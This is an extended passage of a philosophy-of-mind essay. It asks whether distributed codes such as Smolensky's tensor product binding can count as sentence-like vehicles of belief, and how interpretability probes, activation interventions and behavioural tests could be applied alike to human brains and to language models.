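Premise 3 says that distributed codes are not sentence-like vehicles. The four-neuron code for "dogs chase cats" counts against this as a general claim, but it was an easy case because the patterns for the three words came one at a time. It is harder to see how a code could be sentence-like when the whole thought is present at once and every unit takes part in every piece of it. Smolensky (1990) described a general way to build such codes in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism of neural networks.

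### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky starts by dividing a structure into roles and the things that fill them. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of agent (the one who loves) and Mary the role of patient (the one who is loved). We can leave out the verb for now. Each filler and each role gets a vector, a list of numbers that gives the activity of each unit in a group. These vectors keep the arithmetic easy:

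John = (1, 2), Mary = (2, −1), agent = (1, 1), patient = (1, −1)

A negative number means activity below a unit's resting level.

To bind John to the agent role, we multiply each number in John's vector by each number in the agent's. This gives four products, known as the tensor product of the two vectors, and a network needs one unit for each. We can picture the four units as a square, with a row for each of the filler's numbers and a column for each of the role's. Binding Mary to the patient role gives another four numbers for the same units, and adding the two sets gives the pattern for the whole thought.

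| Pattern | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mary as patient | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| **John loves Mary** | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mary as agent | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| John as patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Mary loves John** | 3 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

All four units are active both in the thought that John loves Mary and in the thought that Mary loves John, and none of them stands for John. Each of the two units on the left has the same activity in both thoughts, so an experimenter who recorded only from those two could not tell the thoughts apart.

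Even so, the network can recover who loves whom. To find the agent in "John loves Mary", we multiply each row by the agent vector and add. The top row gives 3 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 2, and the bottom row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 4. Halving (2, 4) gives (1, 2), the vector for John. The same steps with the patient vector give (4, −2) and then (2, −1), the vector for Mary.

Multiplying the agent vector by itself gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, so John's vector comes back at twice its original size and we have to halve the result. Mary's vector disappears because the agent and patient vectors are orthogonal, which means that multiplying them together gives 0 (here, 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0).

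The process also works in the other direction. *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996) describes a network that takes the pattern for a person and returns the role that person plays. In our example, multiplying the columns by John's vector gives (5, 5), which is five times the agent vector.

If the role vectors aren't orthogonal, the answers can get mixed up. Suppose the patient vector is (1, 0) instead. "John loves Mary" then has 3 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row, and the usual steps for finding the agent give (2, 1.5), which is John plus half of Mary. Smolensky calls this intrusion. We can correct it here by multiplying the top row by 0 and the bottom row by 1 and adding the results, which gives exactly (1, 2), the vector for John. Smolensky proves that such a correction always exists if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

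That condition limits how many roles a network can keep apart. Two role units allow only two such vectors, so our four units cannot also represent a verb, and "John loves Mary" would have the same pattern as "John hates Mary". Guarini's own example has a third role for the verb. We can add one by using (1, 1, 0) for agent, (1, −1, 0) for patient and (0, 0, 1) for verb. If "loves" is (3, 1), the square gains a third column containing 3 and 1, and a different verb would change only that column. Other choices of role vectors would spread the verb over all six units.

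### Two thoughts at once

Tensor products don't solve the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn raised about networks that must represent two events at once. If we add the patterns for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", the four units have the values 6, 0, 2 and 0. The patterns for "John loves John" (2, 0, 4, 0) and "Mary loves Mary" (4, 0, −2, 0) add up to the same values. The network therefore can't distinguish two people who love each other from two people who each love themselves.

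No choice of vectors can fix this, as Smolensky notes of similar cases, because the two pairs of thoughts contain the same bindings. In both pairs, each person is an agent once and a patient once.

One solution is to use more specific roles, such as "the one who loves Mary". Another is to treat each whole thought as a filler and bind it to a further role. Suppose (1, 1) marks one thought and (1, −1) the other. The network then needs eight units. Four hold the sum of the two thoughts, which is 6, 0, 2, 0 whether the two people love each other or themselves. The other four hold the difference, which is 0, −2, 0, 6 if they love each other and −2, 0, 6, 0 if they love themselves.

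The same method can put one clause inside another, but each added layer multiplies the number of units needed. If every vector had 1,000 numbers, binding one filler to one role would take a million units. A second layer of roles would raise that to a billion, and a third to a trillion, far more than the brain has neurons. Later schemes compress each product back to the length of the original vectors, which prevents this growth, but the parts they recover are only approximate. A network that needs exact parts can replace each approximate one with the closest known pattern.

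### Whether John is in the pattern

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted 1991), a reply to Smolensky, Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argue that his networks still face Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma of either failing to explain systematicity or merely implementing a language of thought.

Their objection depends on what counts as a part. As Aydede (1997) reports in *Language of Thought*, they stipulate that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if the first is present whenever the second is. The word "John" meets this condition in the written sentence "John loves Mary", since nobody can write the sentence without writing the word. The vector (1, 2) does not meet it, because (1, 2) doesn't appear anywhere in 3, −1, 1, 3. Fodor held the same view in his other work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that constituent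 structure is "a species of the part/whole relation".

Fodor and McLaughlin allow that Smolensky's patterns have constituents in an extended sense, but they accuse him of confusing a representation that has structure with one that only represents structure. A library's shelf mark can stand for a book with twelve chapters without having twelve parts itself. Their main objection is that if the pattern for John isn't there when the thought occurs, it can't affect anything, so no mental process can respond to it.

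This conclusion seems premature. The two units on the right always hold the agent's numbers minus the patient's, so a network can turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" by reversing the signs of those units. The same operation exchanges the roles of any two people, and the network never has to produce John's pattern separately.

Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that only the activities of the four units cause anything, and that none of those activities is the representation of John. But the same reasoning would imply that the individual notes in a chord cause nothing, since the air pressure at a listener's ear is at each moment a single quantity to which every note contributes. Yet a tuning fork will hum if its note is in the chord, and it seems natural to say that the note made it hum.

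They also object that a vector can be taken apart in more than one way. The pattern 3, −1, 1, 3 could also come from a network in which the agent vector is (1, 0) and the patient vector is (0, 1). The agent would then be (3, 1) and the patient (−1, 3). If those vectors stood for Ana and the terrier, the same activity would mean that Ana loves the terrier.

Guarini replies that written sentences have the same problem. Nothing in the string "Jack loves Jill" prevents someone from dividing it into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical machine divides it correctly because its designers built it to treat spaces as boundaries, and a tensor product network divides its patterns correctly because of how its connections are set. This seems right, and it means that neuroscientists can't identify the parts of a pattern from the pattern alone. They also have to find out how the neurons that receive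 it respond.

Fodor and McLaughlin also argue that nothing about networks as such guarantees systematicity. In a passage Guarini quotes, they grant that Smolensky could wire a network to support one thought if and only if the network supports the reverse thought, but they say he could just as well wire it to pair the first thought with a vector that represents *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini answers that "connectionist architecture" is too broad a category to guarantee anything. A network that builds its representations by tensor products can form both "Jack loves Jill" and "Jill loves Jack" once it has vectors for the people, the verb and the roles.

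This answer relies on the assumption that the network lets any filler go with any role. But defenders of classical systems need a similar assumption, since a programmer could write a grammar in which "John" occurs only as a subject. Neither kind of system is automatically systematic, and both need a rule for combining parts that applies to all of them.

### Van Gelder on two kinds of compositionality

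The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought both sides needed a clearer account of what it means to build a representation from parts. His *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989) distinguishes two ways of doing it. A scheme is concatenative if every complex expression literally contains its parts, as sentences and logical formulas do. A scheme is functionally compositional if general and reliable processes can build each expression from its parts and recover them, whether or not the expression contains them.

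His example of the functional kind uses the logician Kurt Gödel's method for turning formulas into numbers. If the symbol for "not" is assigned the number 3 and the letter P the number 5, the formula "not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵, or 1944. Anyone can recover the parts by dividing, because 1944 can be halved exactly three times, leaving 243, which can be divided by three exactly five times. But the numeral "1944" contains neither a 3 nor a 5, which illustrates van Gelder's slogan that "representations of structure need not be structured representations".

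Smolensky's patterns are functionally compositional in this sense, and so are Jordan Pollack's. Pollack trained a network to encode a sequence of items as a single pattern of activity and then recover the items in the right order. According to van Gelder, careful study of Pollack's patterns reveals nothing that could count as the separate items.

Being able to recover the parts isn't enough for thinking, however. Anyone with the key can recover the words of an encrypted letter, but they have to decrypt it before they can draw conclusions from it. If a brain had to unpack every thought before using it, it would be reasoning with the unpacked version, which might well be concatenative.

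Van Gelder sees that more is needed. He points out that in many networks, sentences with similar grammar have similar patterns, so a process could respond to grammar by responding to those similarities. He thinks this gives connectionists the raw materials to explain systematicity, but admits that they had "scarcely begun" to devise such processes. A year later Chalmers published one, a network trained to turn the pattern for an active sentence, such as "John loves Michael", directly into the pattern for its passive form. It also succeeded with sentences it hadn't been trained to transform. Later, Smolensky's *Symbolic functions from neural computation* showed mathematically that networks can compute a class of functions on nested structures without operating on the symbols themselves.

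These results are a good answer to the claim that a process can't respond to parts unless they are separately present. They don't show that such processes can support everything people do with thoughts. Turning active sentences into passive ones is a single operation, while someone reasoning about a dinner invitation may need to combine a dozen beliefs she has never put together before.

### How much of the dispute is about words

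Aydede separates the question of how thinking works from what to call it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of a Classical system requires meaningful parts and processes that respond to how those parts are arranged, but it doesn't require the parts to be physically present. Aydede concludes that physical presence is a detail of implementation, so if Smolensky's networks do what he claims, they have a language of thought, though of a new and interesting kind.

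Guarini draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. He holds that one system implements another only if the higher-level description completely and exactly describes each step. A description in terms of words and grammatical rules wouldn't do this for a tensor product network, so he denies that the network implements a classical system. This is persuasive as a point about classical systems, but Aydede could accept it and still call the network's representations language-like.

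That part of the disagreement is largely verbal, but the claim that processes need separate parts in order to respond to structure is substantive. Aydede thinks it concerns the laws of nature rather than logic, and that in 1997 nobody knew whether it was true. The two camps didn't converge. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument but argues that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. *On being systematically connectionist* found no major defender of the classical view who had conceded in print that networks provide a nonclassical explanation of systematicity.

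Sometimes the presence of the parts makes no difference to behaviour. Suppose we use (1, 0) for agent and (0, 1) for patient. "John loves Mary" then has John's 1 and 2 in the left column and Mary's 2 and −1 in the right column. Each column works like a register in a computer, and John is present in exactly the sense that Fodor and McLaughlin require. But we can turn these columns into those of the original example by simple arithmetic. The original left column is the sum of the two registers, and the original right column is the left register minus the right one.

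Smolensky notes that if every unit in a network just adds up its weighted inputs, networks using the two codes behave identically, although they differ in how damage affects them and what they can easily learn. For such networks, Fodor and McLaughlin's test separates systems that think the same things in the same circumstances. The equivalence fails if units respond in a more complicated way, for example by producing no output until their input crosses a threshold, as neurons do. Then it could matter which code a brain uses, and experiments could bear on the question.

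The register version also shows that a distributed code can pass the strictest of these tests. John is still represented by a pattern over two units, each of which also helps represent other people, but his pattern has a column to itself. So premise 3 is false as a general claim, even by Fodor and McLaughlin's standard. Whether it is true of people depends on which code their brains use.

If Ana's brain uses the fully mixed code, she would have no sentence-like vehicle for her belief on Fodor and McLaughlin's standard. A defender of the language of thought who insists on separately present parts is therefore betting that neuroscience will find such parts in the brain. If the brain lacks them, the parity argument's premise is true. On Aydede's standard, Ana could have sentence-like vehicles whether or not her brain uses the mixed code. Van Gelder would say that the mixed code has compositional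 but not symbolic structure.

Aydede's standard seems better for a theory of belief. The case for sentence-like states was that they would explain how Ana can combine old ideas in new ways and draw conclusions that fit her beliefs. If a mixed code lets her do this, it is hard to see why she would also need a separate patch of activity for each idea. But then anything that processes thoughts in the same way would also meet the standard, including a language model, if one turned out to bind words to roles like this.

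### Separate subspaces in the monkey brain

The best evidence that brains use a comparable code comes from monkeys remembering sequences. In a 2022 study by Yang Xie and colleagues, monkeys saw spots appear one after another at two or three of six possible locations, then had to reproduce the sequence after a delay. During the delay, the researchers tracked thousands of cells in the prefrontal cortex with calcium imaging, which reveals active neurons by changes in their calcium levels.

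They found that the activity was a sum of contributions from separate subspaces, one for each position in the sequence. A subspace is a restricted range of the patterns that a group of neurons could produce. In the John and Mary example, every pattern for someone as agent has the same numbers in its left and right columns, and every pattern for someone as patient has opposite numbers in the two columns. These are two subspaces of the same four units, and changing the agent doesn't affect what the network recovers as the patient.

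The subspaces in the monkeys were spread over large, overlapping groups of neurons. As in Smolensky's scheme, place and order were combined in the activity of the population, not in single cells. The arrangement also held for sequences that hadn't been used to identify it, and it helped to explain the monkeys' behaviour. This is an efficient way to store sequences. Three different locations chosen from six can form 120 sequences, but a brain that stores each location together with its position in the sequence needs only 18 patterns, six for each position.

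Separate subspaces are not by themselves evidence of reusable parts, though. A brain could use one code for locations in first position and an unrelated code for locations in second position. This would keep the two positions distinct, but the code for the top location as the first item would have nothing in common with its code as the second. Tensor product binding requires multiplying the same filler vector by a different role vector for each position.

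Xie and colleagues did find that the locations had a similar arrangement in each subspace, with neighbouring locations represented by similar patterns. We would expect this if the brain reused one code for location. But two unrelated codes might also have this arrangement, because each reflects which locations are close together on the screen. An experiment with items that have no natural layout, such as people's names, would be a better test.

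A later experiment gives stronger evidence of reuse. In 2024 Jingwen Chen and colleagues reported recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys that had to recall sequences of locations forwards or backwards. Each location was first represented in a subspace shared by all items. The activity then moved into one of several memory subspaces, depending on the item's position in the sequence and the direction of recall. When a monkey made a mistake, activity in these memory subspaces predicted which location it would wrongly report and when. The common subspace looks like a filler that the brain can assign to different roles as the task requires.

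Frankland and Greene linked two patches of the human temporal lobe to agents and patients. These patches look more like Smolensky's registers, in which each role has its own units. The brain may use both arrangements, in different areas or for different purposes. The brain scans are too coarse to show how the neurons within each patch combine their activity.

### Predicates and "not"

A remembered sequence has much less structure than a sentence. "Top, then lower left" has fillers and roles, and the monkey can remember it accurately or inaccurately, but none of its parts describes another. It therefore lacks the subjects and predicates that Piccinini says a language-like system must have, and nothing in the monkey experiments required them.

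A tensor product code can easily store a predicate, as it did with the extra column for "loves". But storing "John", "loves" and "Mary" in three labelled positions could be just keeping a list. For the pattern to represent John as loving Mary, the rest of the system has to treat it that way, for example by expecting him to miss her when she is gone. The same requirement applies to symbols on a tape, so it isn't a special weakness of distributed codes. But recordings of a few seconds of memory can't show whether the rest of the system treats the pattern this way.

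Negation is harder to represent. For "John doesn't love Mary", giving "not" its own vector and binding it to its own role works better than reversing the sign of every unit in the pattern for "John loves Mary". With the signs reversed, recovering the agent would give (−1, −2), the opposite of John's vector, but someone who denies that John loves Mary is still thinking about John.

The code must also represent how much of the thought "not" applies to. "The terrier isn't out, and the cat is in" guarantees that the cat is in, but "it isn't true that the terrier is out and the cat is in" doesn't. If a network simply adds a pattern for "not" to the patterns for the two clauses, it gets the same total for both thoughts. To tell them apart, the network has to bind "not" to the terrier clause alone in the first and to the whole combination in the second, which takes the nested roles and extra units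 described earlier.

Other proposals don't use tensor products. Werning (2012), for example, proposes a way for recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the units that produced it, to give meanings to a first-order language, a logical language with names, predicates, "not" and "all". His scheme is compositional but doesn't use symbols. Like Smolensky's, it establishes what a network could do, but not whether neurons do it. To find out, researchers would have to record people's brain activity while they think pairs of thoughts like those about the terrier and the cat, which contain the same ideas and differ only in what "not" applies to.

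## Whether brains and language models can be given the same test

Anyone who denies beliefs to a language model because of what is inside it should be willing to judge Ana's brain by the same standard. The instruments can differ, just as a cook and an astronomer measure temperature differently but mean the same thing by "hotter". To test for belief, researchers can decode content from activity, change the activity and observe the effect, or check whether related answers fit together. How far they can take each method differs greatly between the brain and the network.

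### Decoding a belief from activity

Researchers use probes to look for contents in a network. A probe is a small separate program that uses some of the network's activations to predict something about the text the network is processing, without access to the text itself. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a method in neuroscience in which a program learns to tell from fMRI scans what a person's brain is representing. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare a probe for belief to a brain scan that reveals whether someone considering a claim thinks it is true.

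*Understanding Large Language Models* describes work by Bürger and colleagues, who recorded activations from Llama-3-8B, a small model, while it processed true and false statements. They then trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Using activations from the model's twelfth layer, the probe classified 94% of the test statements correctly.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier methods of detecting belief and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. One probe was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences.

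A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network represents each statement with two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Negating the statement doesn't change the second, so it is 1 for both "dogs have fur" and "dogs don't have fur".

| Statement | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dogs have scales (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
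| Dogs don't have scales (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dogs don't have fur (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The top two rows aren't enough to identify which number matters, so a probe trained only on them may add the numbers. It would then classify those rows perfectly but do no better than chance on the other two. Real language models may have a similar structure. Bürger and colleagues concluded that these models represent truth along two directions, only one of which separates true from false for both affirmative and negated statements.

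A decoder for human brain scans could make the same mistake if the volunteers had read only affirmative sentences, so a fair comparison would use negated sentences for both brains and language models. The brain decoder would still have less detailed data, because each measurement in a scan combines the effects of many neurons, while researchers can read every activation in a network.

### Changing the activity

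Even a reliable probe may find information that the network never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* with Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes used its activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the network might have stored only the list of moves, and the probe might have computed the board from that list. Researchers therefore altered the activations that seemed to represent a square. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using the information the probe had found.

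Millière and Buckner describe a way to test whether such a state can also be wrong, as a belief can. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If researchers use a probe and find that the model represented the subject as plural, they can change that representation to singular without changing anything else. If the model then writes the correct verb, the error probably came from a mistaken representation.

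Researchers can set any activation in a network to any value, or erase the information about one feature. They can also rerun the same sentence from exactly the same starting state, with and without the change. Nobody can do either to Ana. Surgeons sometimes pass a small current through an awake patient's cortex to see whether it interrupts speech, but the current affects all the cells near the electrode. Ana also couldn't reread the sentence from the same starting state, because she would remember having read it before.

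Researchers have begun to trace the steps by which a language model reaches an answer. We would need to do the same in Inspector Clouseau's brain to learn which belief led him to suspect the butler. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers who traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, found that it answers some factual questions by combining separately stored facts. If that is right, at least some of the model's stored information is more modular than anything Ramsey, Stich and Garon could find in Network A.

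People are better suited than language models to tests that use payments, because people care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a payment scheme that rewards honest reports of confidence. Someone who reports a probability of *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. Suppose Ana is 80% sure that the terrier is out. She can expect 84 cents if she reports 80%, 80 cents if she claims to be certain, and 75 cents if she reports 50%. A language model can't spend the money, and it isn't clear that it would want to, so the payments may give it no reason to report honestly.

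Millière and Buckner report an objection by Keeling and Street to reading a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The objection is that a probability for a word is not a degree of confidence in a proposition. A model might give "yes" a low probability because it gives "certainly" a high one.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a model's internal state as belief-like. Each comes in degrees.

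Accuracy requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, since those beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. Accuracy isn't enough by itself, because researchers have to test it on settled facts, where a probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect what is easy to verify online or what most Westerners believe.

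Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If a model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. The decoding should also work for logical combinations of claims. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities decoded for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough either, since a work of fiction can be coherent.

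Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the state when producing its output. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

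None of these conditions requires a sentence-like inner state. The closest one requires decoding to work for combinations such as "A and B". But it concerns which claims researchers can decode, so the state for "A and B" needn't contain the state for A. A network could therefore meet all four conditions and still lack several of the six properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues associate with a language of thought.

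*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, July 2026) tests all four conditions. It applies linear probes, with controls, to the residual stream, which is the list of numbers for each word that successive layers update, and to the output of single attention heads, the components that pass information from one word to another (hence the title). Large models were strongly sensitive to truth. When Mendozza and Søgaard pushed the models' activations along the directions the probes had found, what the models did next reliably changed, as the use condition requires. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that stayed consistent across topics, and the results for single heads were especially encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism,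 which identifies beliefs by a few basic features of what they do.

This is a clear improvement on the probes that failed on "not". The result for uniformity is perhaps the hardest to interpret, because a probe trained on many subjects may find one direction that works for all of them even if the model handles each subject separately. The evidence for use doesn't have this problem, because it comes from changes in the model's behaviour.

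### How people would do

Ana would easily pass a test of accuracy on everyday matters, but she would do less well on coherence. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street were inconsistent too. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people are only coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful, and they require no more of models. So a critic can't dismiss a model's moderate coherence without saying how coherent people are.

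However, the two scores wouldn't measure quite the same thing. The Linda experiment measured the coherence of people's answers, while Mendozza and Søgaard measured the coherence of what their probes decoded. We could compare people's answers with models' answers, but nobody has decoded enough of a person's beliefs to see whether their inner states fit together.

Uniformity might be a harder requirement for Ana to meet than for a model. If she stores some beliefs as maps and others as sentences, a method that decodes one kind may fail on the other, but we wouldn't conclude that she has no beliefs about her street. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, which they include because researchers have little use for a state they can't find systematically. That makes it a reasonable guide for research, but failing to meet it is a poor reason to deny that something has beliefs.

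Nobody has tested the use condition on Ana by altering the vehicle of one of her beliefs to check that it guides what she does. Herrmann and Levinstein don't intend their conditions as a definition of belief that requires such checks. If they did, we couldn't yet say that anybody believes anything. They look inside models because there is less behaviour to study in models than in people, and models' inner workings are far easier to access.

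### Decoding whole propositions

Researchers supply a sentence and a truth probe classifies it as true or false, but the probe doesn't identify which propositions the model represents. In 2024 Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt introduced propositional probes, which go further towards identifying them. From the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", their method produces the propositions that Greg works as a nurse and that Laura works as a physicist.

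The probes first identify the names and occupations, then use a part of the activations that links words belonging together. We can picture this part as a tag. If "Greg" and "nurse" both carry the tag (1, 0), while "Laura" and "physicist" carry (0, 1), multiplying the corresponding numbers in two tags and adding the results gives 1 for Greg and nurse but 0 for Greg and physicist. The probes were trained on simple sentences but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

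This is closer to sentence-like structure than a direction for truth is, because the method recovers parts and how they go together. But it covered a limited set of properties, and it decodes what the text says, which a model can represent without believing, as when a story says that Greg is a nurse.

A newer tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to take a network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Goldstein and Levinstein report that these oracles work far beyond their training examples. They could be very helpful for finding propositions that researchers hadn't thought to look for. But an oracle, like the Othello probe, might work out an answer that the network itself never represents.

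Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct keeps track of what characters in a story believe. In the stories, two characters each change an object, perhaps without the other knowing. They found that when the text says one character can see the other, the model creates a marker for that relation. It then uses the marker to retrieve information about the character being watched and update its representation of the watcher's beliefs.

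In the preprint *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, Steele (2026) studied how language models separate what a character believes from what is real, as when Sally thinks a red box is blue. Steele proposes that the models keep values such as "blue" in one place and use a separate mechanism to select the value a question asks for. In three models, swapping the stored value between questions about belief and questions about reality moved the answer 87% to 95% of the way towards the new value. This looks like role-filler independence, since the same representation of blue can serve as what Sally believes or as what is real. The work is by a single author, though, and needs confirmation.

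*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) found that models' representations of other people's beliefs are structured but easily disrupted by changes in the prompt. Editing the activations could correct wrong answers. These experiments make it harder to say that a network's distributed activity can't track who believes what, though none shows that a model has beliefs of its own.

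### Why behaviour still matters

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes and similar methods are too fragile to establish what a model believes. One reason they give is that researchers find what their own concepts lead them to look for. In Othello-GPT, probes for black and white squares gave very different results from probes for the current player's squares and the opponent's.

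Their main worry is that a probe may not distinguish believing a claim from accepting it. To accept a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act. Ana may think the terrier is probably indoors but act as if it were out, because her cat's life is at stake. Her acceptance guides her actions and fits with her other plans, and similar states could occur in many areas of her life, so it might pass much the same tests as a belief. To tell the two apart, we would change the stakes while keeping the evidence the same. If Ana stopped acting as if the terrier were out once her cat was safely at the vet's, that would show she had only accepted that it was out.

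The same worry applies to neuroscience, and Friedman and Duede take their argument partly from a critique of that field by John Krakauer and colleagues. Researchers had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals applied to the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that prey produce much more localised signals. When they applied localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. If scientists need to observe behaviour to understand a fish's neurons, they presumably also need to observe it to understand Ana's neurons or a model's activations.

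Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to vary the wording of a request, the history of the conversation, the model's training and the tools available to it, and see how the model responds. They expect research on inner mechanisms to contribute too. This seems right, and the two approaches could be combined. For example, researchers could raise the stakes of a decision and check whether the state they had decoded as a belief changed along with the model's choice.

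Another advantage of behavioural tests is that people can take them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, have models choose between two options, compare the reasons the models give with their choices, and test whether the choices reflect a systematic way of deciding. People's stated reasons don't always account for their choices. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers tended to prefer the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, but none mentioned its position as a reason.

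### Differences in learning and memory

Even if a model's code were just like Ana's, its history might prevent its states from being about dogs. Millière and Buckner explain that, on many theories, what a state represents depends on what evolution or learning selected it to do. A network trained only to predict words may have states whose function is to track words. But they also cite Mollo and Millière's argument that later training on human preferences, which rewards factual accuracy, can give some states the function of tracking the world.

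If that argument failed, Ana and the model would differ in an important way. But inner sentences wouldn't remove the difference, because a sentence also needs something to make it about dogs. So the objection doesn't support the sentential requirement.

Memory is a more obvious difference. If Ana hears tonight that the terrier has moved away, she will still believe it next week. A standard language model can use the same news during a conversation, but its weights don't change, so it starts the next conversation without it. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a believer's states must be stable over time, noting that philosophers agree much less about such requirements than about coherence at a single moment.

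Human cases suggest that a poor memory for new events doesn't rule out belief. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him, but he kept many of his old beliefs and could follow a conversation. Nobody concluded that he had no beliefs. A model without lasting memory might similarly keep beliefs from its training and form temporary ones during a conversation.

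Models seem to keep track of changing evidence while they process a text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested this with sequences of symbols generated by a process whose current state was hidden from the model. The best possible observer would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it with each symbol. Suppose the terrier is equally likely to be in or out, and each minute it has an 80% chance of barking if it is out and a 20% chance if it is in. After one bark, the probability that it is out rises to 80%.

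The researchers trained linear probes on 1,000 positions in each sequence and tested them on 4,000 others. The probes recovered these probabilities from the activations of ordinary language models. Because two sets of probabilities can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, the researchers also tested whether the activations carried only that prediction.

"Belief" here has its statistical meaning, a set of probabilities, which has no subject or predicate. But if such a state also guided a system's behavior, it would do much of what we expect a belief to do without being much like a sentence.

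### Whether models act on what they represent

Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models represent the world. They consider several theories of representation and argue that models satisfy them all. These theories require, for example, that an inner state carry information, affect what the system does or mirror the structure of what it represents. In one study they cite, researchers recovered the locations of places around the world from activations in Llama-2, a model trained only on text. These representations seem more like a map than a list of sentences.

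Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that models have the dispositions to act that belief and desire involve. A model would need outputs stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of a goal. They find some evidence of this in how models play games, but not enough to settle the question.

This difference could justify treating people and models differently even if both used the same code. Schwitzgebel and Dennett would both care about it, because they think a believer's actions matter more than its inner format. The difference also depends on which system we consider. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein could say that language models did no long-term planning. Friedman and Duede now describe systems that search the web, write code and send e-mails, which gives researchers far more behaviour to study. If such a system still had no stable goals, that would be a reason to doubt that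 it had beliefs, whatever the format of its inner states.

### Agents that keep their beliefs in English

Some systems give a language model lasting memory and goals by storing them as text, and these systems literally meet the sentential requirement. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the characters in Smallville, a simulated town created by Park and colleagues. A program writes each character's observations to a file in English sentences. A language model then selects the relevant sentences and uses them to plan the character's day. One character began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and went round the town inviting everyone and asking what activities they would like. The stored sentences affect what the character does in ways that make sense given their meanings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires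 in Fodor's sense, and that "their language of thought is English". Deleting a line removes one belief and leaves the rest of the file unchanged, whereas no one can remove a single belief from Ana in this way.

A supporter of the parity argument can object that this is backwards, because if Ana's brain contains no sentences, the requirement implies that a character in a simulated town has beliefs and Ana doesn't. A defender of the requirement can reply that Ana does have mental sentences, so both she and the character may qualify. Or the defender can reply that a sentence in a file is only a note until something reads it, and that a language model reads it here, with activations as distributed as Ana's. This second reply is plausible, but it applies the requirement to the process that uses the stored sentence instead of to the sentence itself. The defender then has to show that this process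 is sentence-like in Ana but not in the model, and the English in the file can't help show that.
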